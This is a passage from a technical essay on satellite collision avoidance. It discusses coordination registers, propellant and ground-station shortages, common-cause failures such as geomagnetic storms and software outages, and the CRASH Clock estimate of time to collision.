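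In December 2025, one of nine spacecraft from a Chinese launch passed about 200 m from STARLINK-6079. Nicolls said that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with satellites already in orbit. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known objects, and that the encounter, if confirmed, came nearly 48 hours after the spacecraft separated from the rocket. Thubron reports both accounts in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite*. They are compatible, because a launch company can finish its task correctly before the new satellites' owners start sharing the satellites' paths.

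SpaceX can observe some of the satellites whose operators do not share their trajectories. Nicolls estimates that Stargaze tracks about 90% of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits. If the untracked 10% were spread evenly, about 30 of the 650 would neither share their trajectories nor appear in Stargaze. Observation also reveals only burns already under way, so it cannot replace a published plan when two fleets are both about to move.

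#### Who should run the register

SpaceX's platform gives the operator of the largest fleet control over a service its neighbours depend on. Participants must share their trajectories to receive Stargaze data. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Comes Up With Yet Another New Business Model* compares this to social media, where users give up their data in exchange for the service. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026) reports that SpaceX has also agreed to exchange Stargaze observations for access to a US military catalogue, and that companies in the industry worry about the effect on commercial tracking services.

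The US government's alternative is the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), and the results of the Starling test were meant to inform its design. The White House proposed cancelling TraCSS in the 2026 budget, but Congress restored part of the money, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX відкриє безплатний доступ до Stargaze навесні, вимагаючи натомість дані від операторів* (2026). In August 2026 TraCSS was still a pilot, and Mediasat reports that it had 70 major users. If Starlink is included, it accounts for most of the satellites TraCSS covered.

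Some experts warn that several providers may give operators conflicting data. Two registers could also bring back the mutual delay. If one satellite's operator submits a new path to TraCSS while the other satellite's operator submits one to SpaceX's platform, each register may check the new path against an outdated path for the other satellite and accept it. Starlink publishes its ephemerides on several platforms, which reduces this risk for its own encounters. For encounters between two other fleets, the registers would have to exchange every accepted path before either satellite could safely act on it.

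## Shared resources that can run out

Choosing which satellite gives way settles a conjunction only if that satellite has enough propellant to manoeuvre and can send its new path to the ground. A constellation can run short of such resources through exhaustion or starvation. Exhaustion occurs when total demand exceeds supply, so some needs go unmet however the operator divides the supply. In starvation, there is enough for most satellites, but the same ones go without every time. Fleet averages can hide starvation because most satellites are doing well.

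| Resource | Who draws on it | What makes it run short |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant | One satellite | Frequent dodging, which depends partly on other operators |
| Battery charge | One satellite | Heavy work while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow |
| Onboard computing and storage | One satellite | Many candidate paths to test, or images waiting for a ground contact |
| Ground-station time | All satellites that use the station | Many satellites in view at once |
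| Links between satellites | The satellites at both ends and all those whose traffic passes through | Detours around busy or broken links |
| Screening capacity | All operators that use the service | Frequent updates and long lists of candidate paths |
| Operators' attention | All satellites of one operator, and other operators waiting for a reply | Many unusual conjunctions at the same time |

The first three rows list private resources, which one satellite cannot take from another. Satellites in a fleet can still run out of them at about the same time, because identical satellites in similar traffic use them at similar rates.

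Automation mainly saves human attention. Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2026. Half an hour of human work on each would have taken more than 100,000 hours, or about 100 full-time staff. SpaceX coordinated with other operators only "hundreds of times" in that period, or fewer than once per 200 manoeuvres.

### The manoeuvre budget

In an October 2022 filing, SpaceX budgeted 350 avoidance manoeuvres for each second-generation satellite. Chen and colleagues, in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, assume that a satellite must leave orbit once it has used up this budget. *Edge Computing in Low-Earth Orbit* (2023) adds that the budget covers a five-year life, or 70 manoeuvres a year. The table shows how long the budget would last at other rates. The figure for 2025 comes from Thiele and colleagues.

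| Manoeuvres per satellite per year | Origin of the rate | Years until the 350th |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Starlink average, half-year to November 2022 | 29 |
| 36 | Starlink average, half-year to November 2025 | 9.7 |
| 46 | Second-generation satellites, half-year to May 2026 | 7.6 |
| 70 | Rate that uses the budget in five years | 5.0 |
| 92 | Twice the rate of 46 | 3.8 |

The Starlink averages already include any follow-on manoeuvres in cascades. At 46 manoeuvres a year, a satellite finishes its five years with a third of its budget left. If the rate doubled, it would use up the budget 14 months early.

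Steady growth could have the same effect. If a satellite made 46 manoeuvres in its first year and 20% more each year after that, it would make 342 in five years. With growth of 25%, it would make 378 and exceed the budget. Starlink's average over both generations rose from 36 to about 42 between the last two half-yearly reports, an increase of roughly a sixth in six months. Two reports are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the rate can change quickly compared with a satellite's lifetime.

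Satellites launched together would also reach the limit at about the same time. If each satellite dodges 46 times a year on average and their encounters are independent, about two thirds of them would make their 350th manoeuvre within five months of the average date. The operator would have to replace most of that generation within about a year, even though each satellite had managed its propellant correctly.

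The number 350 is probably a planning assumption rather than a physical limit. In a debris plan for one of its systems, SpaceX describes propulsion that has to cover the climb to the operating altitude, station-keeping, collision avoidance and disposal. Ayala Fernández, Radtke and Stoll, in *Impact of Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres on Large Satellite Constellations*, count four changes of velocity per avoidance, one to take the satellite out of danger, one to return it to its old altitude, and two to let it catch up with its slot. If all four were 1.2 cm per second, as in the earlier example, 350 avoidances would take about 17 m per second, compared with about 100 m per second for the climb from 300 to 480 km alone.

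A satellite that makes small, early burns could therefore exceed 350 avoidances by using a little of the propellant meant for other purposes. Chen and colleagues assume that it must leave orbit at that point, which is probably too pessimistic. Late warnings reduce this margin because later burns have to be larger.

### Who pays for caution and silence

How often a satellite has to dodge depends partly on other operators' choices. Suppose a fleet using SpaceX's stricter risk limit has 100 encounters with a fleet using the customary limit, and all of them require action under the stricter limit. With a position uncertainty of 100 m, only about 40 require action under the customary one. Even if the fleets split those 40 equally, the cautious fleet makes about 80 of the 100 manoeuvres because it handles the rest alone, although both fleets benefit from the lower risk.

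An operator that shares nothing can shift far more of the burden onto others, because they have to rely on poorer tracking. In the earlier illustration, poorer tracking raised the miss distance that triggers a Starlink manoeuvre from 440 m to 3.2 km. The number of encounters within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so the operator's satellite can cause about 50 times as many manoeuvres as it would with a good published ephemeris.

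Unanswered messages shift the burden in the same way. When a dangerous conjunction involves a satellite without contact information, SpaceX looks for another way to reach the operator. If that fails, SpaceX moves its own satellite, which uses propellant and spares the other operator from having to attend to the conjunction. The satellite Tiantie Keji caused 1,809 manoeuvres in half a year, as many as the entire budgets of five Starlink satellites allow.

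### Contention for ground stations

Suppose twelve satellites pass a ground station on every orbit, and each needs eight minutes to send its data. The station has two antennas and is in range of the satellites for forty minutes, during which any satellite can use any slot. Demand is 96 antenna-minutes and supply is 80, so the station can serve only ten of the twelve.

If the station always serves satellites in the same order of priority, the same two satellites never transmit. This would be hard to see in the station's statistics, because both antennas are always busy and most satellites get all the time they need. If the station instead starts each orbit where it left off in the queue, every satellite misses its contact on one orbit in six, and never on two in a row. With 90-minute orbits, each satellite's contacts are then at most about three hours apart.

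Choosing ten satellites at random on each orbit gives the same average as rotation but does not limit how long a satellite can wait. In a year (about 5,800 orbits), one of the twelve would probably miss six contacts in a row and go more than ten hours without one.

Rotation spreads the shortage among the satellites but does not remove it. Each satellite still collects eight minutes' worth of data per orbit and can send only six minutes and forty seconds' worth on average. It has to discard a sixth of its data, or its storage will fill up.

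A missed contact can also make collisions harder to avoid. A satellite that depends on this station cannot announce a new burn until its next contact, so other fleets learn of the burn an orbit later. Trajectory messages are short, so the station could give every satellite 20 seconds to send them before allocating the remaining time. That would take four of the 80 antenna-minutes, plus the time to repoint the antennas. If satellites have links to each other, one without a contact can also send its message through a neighbour, but a heavily used relay may become the new bottleneck.

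Simulations of autonomous constellations can easily miss this kind of starvation. *Scalable Autonomous Decentralized Constellation Tasking on Asynchronous Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Stephenson and Schaub, 2024) simulates satellites that photograph wildfires and can each store 50 images. A satellite with full storage cannot take another picture. When it is in range of one of seven ground stations, it sends down one image per second, so it can empty its storage in less than a minute. The model has no stated limit on how many satellites a station can serve at once, so they never compete for an antenna.

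### Satellites that choose the same task

Satellites that decide independently can also waste resources by doing the same job twice. In *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Satellite Agile Earth Observing Scheduling Under Various Communication Assumptions*, Herrmann, Stephenson and Schaub trained a policy on one satellite working alone, then gave every satellite a copy. Every six minutes, each satellite chose to photograph a target, send data down, recharge its battery or slow its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn it). If two satellites photographed the same target, only the first to send the image down earned a reward.

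The team tested single orbital planes of 4 to 40 satellites, and constellations of up to 11 planes with four satellites each. They scattered 200 to 3,200 targets over the Earth and ran each combination 16 times. When all satellites could tell each other which targets they had already photographed, the constellation earned about 1.3 times as much reward as when they exchanged nothing.

In a further version, satellites could communicate only when they had a clear line of sight. Planes of four or seven satellites then did no better than silent ones, while planes of ten or more did practically as well as those with unlimited communication. Geometry explains the jump. The line between neighbours must clear the Earth and about 100 km of atmosphere. For satellites at 500 km and an Earth radius of *R*ᴇ, this requires the number in the plane to exceed

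π / arccos[(*R*ᴇ + 100 km) / (*R*ᴇ + 500 km)] ≈ 9.2.

Losing a few satellites could therefore suddenly reduce coordination. If an orbital plane of ten satellites lost one and the operator spaced the remaining nine evenly, no satellite would have a line of sight to its neighbours.

Satellites in dense planes produced duplicates even with unlimited communication. They reported only the targets they had finished, so two of them could choose the same target in the same six-minute interval. A satellite covers about 24 degrees of its orbit in that time, which is also the spacing between neighbours in a plane of 15. Herrmann and colleagues found no duplicates in planes of up to ten satellites with at least 800 targets.

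#### Sharing intentions

Satellites can avoid most of these duplicates by announcing what they are about to do. Stephenson, Mantovani and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Optimality of a Distributed RL-Based Autonomous Earth-Observing Constellation*, use the following procedure:

1. A satellite keeps its current request until it has taken the image or the target is out of range. It then withdraws its announcement.
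2. It chooses its next request from those that no satellite has fulfilled or announced.
3. It announces the choice, and the others ignore that request for the time being.
4. If it succeeds, all satellites delete the request permanently. If it fails, the request becomes available again.

They tested this with four satellites in one orbit, spaced 0.1, 1 or 10 degrees apart, and with four satellites in two planes. They spread up to 10,000 requests evenly over the Earth, or placed up to 3,000 in cities. For comparison, they gave a conventional optimiser two hours to find the best joint schedule.

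With up to 5,000 evenly spread requests, the satellites in one orbit matched the optimiser. With more, they outperformed its two-hour schedule and collected at least 90% of the theoretical maximum value. Requests in cities were harder, and the single-orbit satellites collected at least 90% of the two-hour schedule's value and 77% of the theoretical maximum. The two-plane constellation stayed above 75% of the two-hour schedule's value. A satellite needed less than 10 milliseconds for each choice, so it could respond immediately to new requests.

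These results assume that every announcement arrives before the next satellite chooses. Delays would lead some satellites to duplicate tasks again, just as a late ephemeris lets two satellites dodge in the same direction. A satellite that breaks down after announcing a task could also keep others from doing it, so announcements should expire automatically.

Sharing intentions does not prevent starvation. When requests were scarce and the satellites were far apart, the leading satellite took most of the requests because it reached each target first. Stephenson and colleagues found the same pattern in the optimiser's schedules, so a schedule with a nearly optimal total can still leave some satellites with little to do. A single operator may not mind, since an image has the same value whichever satellite takes it. The imbalance matters if the satellites have different owners or if the extra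 work wears out the leader early.

Stephenson and Schaub discourage duplication by reducing the reward for it. In their wildfire simulation, a repeat image within 30 minutes earns only a fraction of the usual reward, equal to the time since the last image divided by 30 minutes. A repeat after six minutes earns a fifth. Satellites exchange records every five minutes. In one layout, four satellites follow each other 20 degrees apart at 800 km, so each reaches a fire about 5.6 minutes after the one ahead. A follower may therefore receive the record of the previous image only seconds before reaching the fire, when it may already have started turning towards it.

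### Service lost during manoeuvres

A dodge can also interrupt a satellite's work. Chen and colleagues write that most satellites cannot serve users while manoeuvring, and that each interruption can last for hours. For the duration, they cite a 2000 paper on the Galileo navigation satellites and ESA's general questions and answers about space debris, not measurements of Starlink. If each of 46 manoeuvres a year interrupted service for three hours, a satellite would be out of service 1.6% of the time. In a fleet of 10,000, that would be about 160 satellites at any moment.

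Ayala Fernández and colleagues simulated how much coverage a communications constellation loses when a satellite leaves its slot to dodge another object. Their constellation had 1,080 satellites at 600 km, in 24 planes of 45. If a satellite dodged by arriving 1 km ahead or behind, it lost at most about 0.04% of its normal coverage area. If it instead changed its height at the encounter by 200 m, it lost up to about 1.2%, because this required a larger change of orbit and the satellite drifted further from its slot. At least two satellites covered every point between 67 degrees north and 67 degrees south, so users would hardly notice such losses.

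The laser links between satellites also changed little. In the worst case, the distance to a neighbour changed by about 30 km and the horizontal pointing angle by almost 0.8 degrees, while in normal operation the distance ranged from 970 to 2,060 km and the angle from −55 to 55 degrees. A laser terminal that can follow its neighbours in normal operation should therefore be able to follow them during a dodge, provided it has the new path.

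*Edge Computing in Low-Earth Orbit* compares two weeks of Starlink orbit data from January 2023 with conjunction reports. It also concludes that the effect on the network is limited, and argues that operators can plan the orientation of links around a controlled manoeuvre. But neither study measured users' connections, and the simulation treats each burn as an instantaneous change of velocity, so it leaves out the time a satellite spends turned away from its users to point its thruster. This could be the largest part of the loss, and operators could measure it by comparing their manoeuvre logs with their records of interrupted connections.

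### How to check for shortages

An assessor can divide the demand for each resource by its capacity. At 46 manoeuvres a year over a five-year life, demand is 230 manoeuvres and capacity is 350, so the ratio is 0.66. The ratio for the ground station above is 1.2.

The demand figure should come from a surge rather than an average month. Starlink satellites made 6,873 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2021 to May 2022, according to Wccftech's *Starlink Moved Its Satellites 1,700 Times To Evade Russian Missile Debris*. Of these, 1,700 were to avoid debris from Cosmos 1408, and they raised demand by a third. The break-up of a satellite within the constellation would cause a more sudden surge. When Ayala Fernández and colleagues simulated such a break-up, they found 217 approaches closer than 1 km in a week, five of them with a collision risk above 1 in 100,000.

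Where jobs have to queue, a ratio just below 1 is still too high. In the simplest queueing model, jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If the ratio is ρ, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a job. Suppose an analyst spends an average of half an hour on each difficult conjunction. If this work fills half of the analyst's time, a new case waits half an hour on average. If a surge raises that share to 90%, the average wait rises to four and a half hours, which is as long as the time between the unannounced burn that endangered STARLINK-32710 and closest approach.

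To rule out starvation, the assessor needs a limit on each satellite's longest wait as well as the average. If a station serves *c* of *m* satellites per orbit in strict rotation, each satellite gets a contact at least once every *m*/*c* orbits, rounded up. For ten out of twelve, this is two orbits. The assessor can compare that limit with how long a satellite can wait. A satellite that stores 50 images and takes 20 per orbit fills its storage after two and a half orbits, so it can wait two orbits but not three. The limit holds only if a satellite whose contact fails keeps its place at the front of the queue.

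Finally, each critical resource needs a reserve that routine work may not use. A satellite that spends its last propellant on avoiding collisions cannot leave orbit under its own power, and its neighbours then have to avoid it. If an operator sets aside 70 of the 350 manoeuvres, the other 280 last 6.1 years at 46 a year, or three years if the rate doubles. The satellite should start its descent when it reaches the reserve, while it can still avoid other objects on the way down.

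The same principle applies to the 20-second slots at the ground station and to an analyst who stays free for emergencies. The planner that handles routine work should not decide what counts as an emergency, because it could use up the reserve by labelling ordinary jobs as urgent. The operator can instead fix the condition in advance, such as a Pc above 1 in 10,000.

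## Faults that strike many satellites at once

A reserve of propellant, antenna time or human attention works well when satellites need it one at a time. It can run out when many need it in the same hour, and it is useless if the fault that makes them need it also stops them from using it. The loss of several satellites for one shared reason is called a common-cause failure. Large fleets are exposed to such failures because one company builds the satellites to a few designs, gives them the same software and feeds them data from the same sources.

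| What satellites share | How one fault can reach many of them | Which satellites it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A weak component fails under the same stress wherever it is installed | Those of the same design or production batch |
| Software | Every copy responds wrongly to the same input, date or command | Those running the same version |
| Data | A wrong, late or missing message misleads everyone who relies on it | Those of every operator that uses the source |
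| Environment | A solar storm changes drag or radiation | Those in the affected orbits, whoever owns them |

These faults also differ in timing. Weak parts wear out at different moments, so a shared hardware flaw often appears as a run of failures over weeks or months. A software fault that only an unusual conjunction triggers can stay hidden for years, then affect satellites one by one. If the trigger is a date or a command to the whole fleet, every copy fails at once. The same is true of identical copies of a learned policy.

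### How a small shared fraction weakens a backup

Suppose two satellites are on course to collide and either could prevent the collision alone. Each fails to respond with probability *p* = 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*², or 1 in 100 million.

The beta-factor model, which engineers devised for nuclear power stations in the 1970s, drops the assumption of independence. It supposes that a fraction β of each satellite's failures comes from causes that disable the other as well, while the rest are the satellite's own. Then

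P(both fail) = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

| β | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | the same |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million | 2 times |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 100 times |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |

For small β, the joint risk is about 1 + β/*p* times what it would be if failures were independent. A given β therefore multiplies the risk more when the satellites are more reliable. If each side fails in 1% of cases, as in the earlier example of dividing responsibility by time, a β of 10% raises the joint risk about elevenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

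Joint failures are rare, so an operator can seldom measure β directly. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, engineers estimate it from a checklist of design features, and typical results lie between 1% and 10%. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit or none. Adding a third satellite or a third backup computer would therefore reduce the independent term but not β*p*. Real shared causes usually affect only some of the satellites exposed to them, so an assessor must also consider how many.

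Leaving β out can hide the worst case. *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026), a mathematical model of low Earth orbit, assumes that avoidance on different satellites is independent. Warnings expire at a rate ν, and the system deals with each of *q* waiting conjunctions at a rate μ/*q*, so the chance that a warning expires before the system deals with it is ν/(ν + μ/*q*). If a service that all the satellites depend on stopped, μ would drop to zero everywhere and avoidance would fail on all of them at once.

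### The 22 cases in which the risk stayed too high

Starlink's record gives a rough idea of both *p* and β. SpaceX reported 22 cases in which a satellite missed its risk target, against 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the same half-year, or about 1 failure in 9,400 attempts. The rate was similar for both generations of satellite, at about 1 in 10,900 for the first and 1 in 8,900 for the second, as one would expect if the cause lay outside the satellites.

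| Cause given by SpaceX | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar predictions of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched objects that nobody had yet screened properly | 5 |
| Outage of Space-Track.org, so the CDM came too late | 3 |
| Manoeuvring satellite with an inaccurate ephemeris or none | 2 |

Half of the 22 cases came in groups. Five involved the same object, RBSP A, a retired NASA probe with long booms and an elongated orbit, which radar tracks poorly. Three involved spacecraft from a single CAS Space launch on 10 December 2025. Another three were caused by Space-Track.org, and these matter most for β because an outage there can also deprive the other satellite's operator of a warning. They make up 14% of the cases, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly lie between 3% and 35%.

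SpaceX attributed none of the 22 cases to its thrusters or onboard software, so a second avoidance computer on each satellite, fed the same messages, would probably not have helped in any of them. A second source of orbit data or a second route for delivering CDMs might have helped in most.

SpaceX does not give the miss distances or the remaining collision probabilities, so nobody outside the company can tell how dangerous the 22 cases were. It also doesn't say whether the three delayed CDMs belonged to one outage or several, or how many other satellites were waiting for messages at the time. The count covers only failures that SpaceX noticed, so a satellite that dodged because of a wrong but plausible prediction would appear among the successful manoeuvres.

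### Parts that fail in the same way

The same SpaceX report lists four satellites that lost the ability to manoeuvre, all through suspected hardware failure. One failed on 29 March 2026 and the other three between 3 and 14 June. If four failures were spread at random over the seven months from December, three would come within eleven days of each other only about 3% of the time. The cluster is weak evidence of a shared cause, because almost any short list contains some pattern that looks unlikely in hindsight.

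For all four failures, SpaceX identified sensitive components and removed them from future designs, which implies that it considered the weakness a property of the design. This change protects only satellites that SpaceX has not yet built, though for one of the failures it also released software updates to reduce the chance of a repeat. SpaceX does not name the components or state how many satellites in orbit still contain them. An assessor would need that number to judge how large a common failure could become.

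Knowing the rate of ordinary failures helps operators recognise a shared one. Ali and colleagues put a Starlink satellite's average probability of failure at 0.0128% a day, or about 1.3 failures a day in a fleet of 10,000. Their figure presumably includes satellites that SpaceX retired early, because it implies more than 200 failures in half a year, compared with the four losses of control. If failures were independent, ten or more would occur on the same day about once in a million days. An operator who sees ten failures in a day can safely assume a common cause and start looking for it.

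On 8 March 2026 SpaceX began to bring down 45 satellites that were less than five years old. Forty of them have numbers between 4279 and 5042, including five in a row, and more from the same range followed in April. SpaceX gives no reason for retiring this group, but says that it retires satellites based on long-term reliability forecasts and accepts that many of them would never have failed. A flaw shared by satellites built at about the same time would explain why SpaceX began retiring these on the same day, but so would the planned replacement of an ageing group. If they did share a flaw, retiring them while they could still manoeuvre was sound.

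### Storms that reach every satellite at an altitude

In a geomagnetic storm, charged particles from the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field and heat the upper atmosphere. The atmosphere expands, which increases drag on satellites in low orbits. Two such storms affected Starlink in very different ways.

#### February 2022: the satellites failed

SpaceX launched 49 satellites on 3 February 2022 into an initial orbit that dipped to about 210 km. SpaceX said it chose the low orbit so that drag would quickly remove any satellite that failed its first checks. A storm arrived the next day and made the drag as much as 50% higher than on previous launches. SpaceX put the satellites into a safe mode, flying edge-on to reduce the drag.

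The drag then prevented the satellites from leaving safe mode and starting to climb, according to SpaceX's preliminary analysis, quoted in the UK Space Agency's *Recently launched Starlink satellites hit by geomagnetic storm* (2022). SpaceX expected to lose up to 40 satellites. *CosmicDancePro* (Basak, Pal and Bhattacherjee, 2026), a study of how solar storms affect satellite networks, gives the final number as 38.

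The storm was only moderate, and perhaps no component broke. The satellites were lost because they were all in the same vulnerable orbit on the same day, and SpaceX had the same remedy for all of them. But this explanation may be incomplete. *NORAD Tracking of the February 2022 Starlink Satellites* (2023) raises the possibility that 32 of them were lost immediately, and recommends that researchers consider mechanisms other than drag.

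#### May 2024: the predictions failed

The geomagnetic storm of 10 to 12 May 2024 was the strongest in more than 20 years. Basak and colleagues estimate that it raised the density of the upper atmosphere to as much as 20 times its usual level. One Starlink satellite at 566 km sank by 716 m in a day. OneWeb's satellites, at 1,200 km, were hardly affected.

Starlink satellites normally correct their altitude in batches every two or three days. During the geomagnetic storm of May 2024, typically 35 to 45% of the satellites in each shell climbed at the same time. In *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, Parker and Linares (2024) counted manoeuvres across low Earth orbit by looking for satellites that rose more than 100 m in three hours. Before the storm, about 300 of nearly 10,000 working satellites met this threshold. Afterwards thousands did, most of them Starlinks.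 Parker and Linares conclude that nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit manoeuvred at once.

Each satellite followed its station-keeping rules, but together their manoeuvres invalidated a large part of the position forecasts that everyone used for screening, which were already poor. Even the US government's forecast from the day before underestimated the storm's strength at onset by 100 to 300, on a scale where the storm reached 400. Parker and Linares judge that the manoeuvres and poor forecasts together made it very difficult or impossible to identify conjunctions during the storm and in the following days. Screening had to restart from new positions after the satellites moved, and again after the storm passed.

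An error in predicted drag quickly becomes an error in position. A presentation at the National Academies (2025) reports that the orbit of NASA's Aura satellite, at about 695 km, sank by 70 m a day during the two days of the storm instead of the predicted 37.5 m. Aura was therefore 32.5 m lower than predicted after one day and 65 m lower after two. Since an altitude error of 1 km shifts a satellite by about 140 km a day, Aura was about 2 km ahead of its predicted position after the first day and 9 km ahead after the second.

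An error of this size can keep Pc below the level that normally triggers an alarm. The formula for Pc given earlier assumes the same uncertainty in every direction. Drag errors lie mostly along the satellite's path, so the product of a long and a short uncertainty replaces σ². With uncertainties of 9 km in one direction and 100 m in the other, and a combined radius of 10 m, even a predicted direct hit has a Pc of only about 6 in 100,000. Two days ahead, an operator who stated the uncertainty honestly would see nothing above the customary threshold, while one who understated it would rely on a position that was kilometres out.

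Most of the satellites survived. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites Due to Pre-conditioning of Intense Space Weather* (2024) examines a dozen that re-entered around the time of the storm. Some may already have been descending, because Basak and colleagues found a satellite, probably retired, that SpaceX had allowed to sink.

Service also mostly continued. SpaceX told the FCC that the average user lost less than a minute of service on the day of the storm's peak, according to Light Reading's *SpaceX, Iridium boast of resilience during geomagnetic storm*. Basak and colleagues measured repeated outages of tens of seconds and the loss of up to 60% of the data that users sent. A constellation can therefore seem to work normally for its customers while its operators have little idea which satellites are about to pass close to each other.

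### A fault on the ground in July 2025

On 24 July 2025, by contrast, Starlink's users lost their connections for about two and a half hours while the satellites kept working. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software services that operate its core network, and Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) reports that the company ruled out a problem with the satellites or other hardware. ISPreview's *Starlink Says Global Broadband Outage Caused by Internal Software Failure* (2025) reports that the outage affected all terminals. Starlink had more than six million users at the time, according to TechCentral's *Starlink suffers rare global outage*.

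ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements of the network, supports this explanation. Connections returned gradually and in no clear regional pattern, as they would if software were rebuilding the routes through thousands of moving satellites. The trigger was reportedly a software upgrade to computing clusters on the ground. The network's thousands of satellites and many ground stations made it highly redundant, but all of them depended on one set of programs. Releasing an upgrade in stages limits this kind of damage only if each stage has its own copy of whatever the upgrade changes.

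The outage is weak evidence about collision avoidance, because a satellite can plan burns on board using the CDMs it has stored. If the same fault had also stopped new CDMs from reaching the fleet, the satellites would have missed late changes by other operators. Roughly 900 close approaches a day follow soon after an unannounced manoeuvre, so about 90 would fall in an average period of two and a half hours.

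### How much safety different software buys

One defence against shared software faults is to have separate teams write separate programs. If one program mishandles a conjunction, the other should still respond. This defence would be very strong if the programs failed independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

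The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The published counts give a β of about 2%. Two programs picked at random both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, so a program shared about 2% of its failures with any given other program. A pair that fails only when both programs fail would therefore fail about 54 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the pair would have failed nearly 2,000 times less often. When Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the groups failed 19 times less often than a single program did on average.

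The programmers did not copy each other's mistakes. They often made different mistakes that mattered on the same difficult inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already described this effect mathematically in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

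mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Two programs written by teams that never communicate will fail together at the rate independence predicts only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one conjunction in 100 is hard, and that each program fails on 1% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each program's overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, but the two fail together once in a million conjunctions, a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

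The experiment used students and a single problem, so the size of the effect may be quite different for professional avoidance software. The direction is probably the same, because some conjunctions are harder than others. For example, a second team's program would have to work with the same inconsistent radar predictions of RBSP A as the first.

An operator can therefore gain some safety from a second program but may not multiply the two failure rates in a safety case. The same applies to two fleets that use different software in the same orbital shell. Satellites from different fleets probably share fewer faults than two from the same fleet, but if both fleets take their warnings from one source, they can fail together even if their programs are completely different. Starlink's 22 cases suggest that, at least at present, independent data would be more worthwhile than a second program.

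### If every satellite stopped manoeuvring

The damage that the worst common-cause failure could do depends partly on how long satellites can go without manoeuvring. Thiele and colleagues measure this with their CRASH Clock, the expected time until two tracked objects come close enough that they could collide if all manoeuvres stop, including station-keeping, and satellites lose control of their orientation.

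They divide low Earth orbit into spherical layers 1 km thick, count the objects in each, and apply the gas-particle formula that they also used to estimate approaches within 1 km. If *n* is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, *A* the area within which two of them could touch, *v* their average relative speed and *V* the volume, close approaches between satellites occur at the rate

½ × *n*² × *A* × *v* × *V*.

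The factor of ½ avoids counting each pair twice. For randomly oriented orbits, the average relative speed is 4/3 of the orbital speed, or about 10 km per second.

In June 2025 the main Starlink region around 550 km was about 30 km thick and contained about 3,600 satellites, or 2 per 10 million cubic kilometres. With an area of 300 m², the formula gives 0.09 close approaches a day, or one every 11 days. Including all other altitudes, debris and old rocket bodies shortens the interval to 5.5 days, which gives a 17% chance of at least one close approach within 24 hours.

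The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the objects. Thiele and colleagues used an area of 300 m², which corresponds to two satellites whose centres pass within 10 m of each other. They chose this distance because a second-generation Starlink satellite is about 29 m long, and two long, thin objects at random angles can touch when their centres are 10 m apart. Satellites this close can also miss each other, so the clock measures the time to a possible collision rather than a certain one. With a distance of 4.8 m, based on the average surface area of satellites in large constellations, the clock for June 2025 is 23 days.

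In a simulation of the actual orbits, approaches closer than 100 m occurred every 42 minutes, compared with every 60 minutes according to the formula. The orderly layout of constellations therefore did not make close approaches rarer overall, although the simulation used only one set of starting positions.

The clock has since fallen as operators have launched more satellites. The table combines values from Thiele and colleagues with values from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026) page, all for the 10 m distance.

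| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| 1 January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| 25 June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| 26 January 2026 | 3.8 days | 23% |
| 4 May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

An earlier version of the paper put the clock at about 2.8 days for 2025. According to Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another*, the team came to think this was too short and revised the calculation. Aaron Rosengren, an engineer who was not involved, told Scientific American that the exact number matters less than the trend. The 17% chance applies to all tracked objects in low Earth orbit together, although the magazine's article, *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions*, attributes it to the average satellite. The risk for any one satellite is thousands of times smaller.

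A newer calculation supports the shorter values. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calculated about 4 days for January 2026, using areas based on the dimensions of each type of object. The 4.8 m distance would give about 16 days for the same month. The two teams are not fully independent, because Sarah Thiele worked on both papers.

Petersen and colleagues also show that the clock depends heavily on how many satellites a fault disables. In their main scenario, the initial X-rays from a one-megaton explosion at 500 km disable 2.9% of satellites, and the clock is at about 250 days. Electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field then damage the rest, disabling 98% within a week, and the clock falls to about 4 days within two weeks. They expect about three collisions in the first 15 days and 20 within two years.

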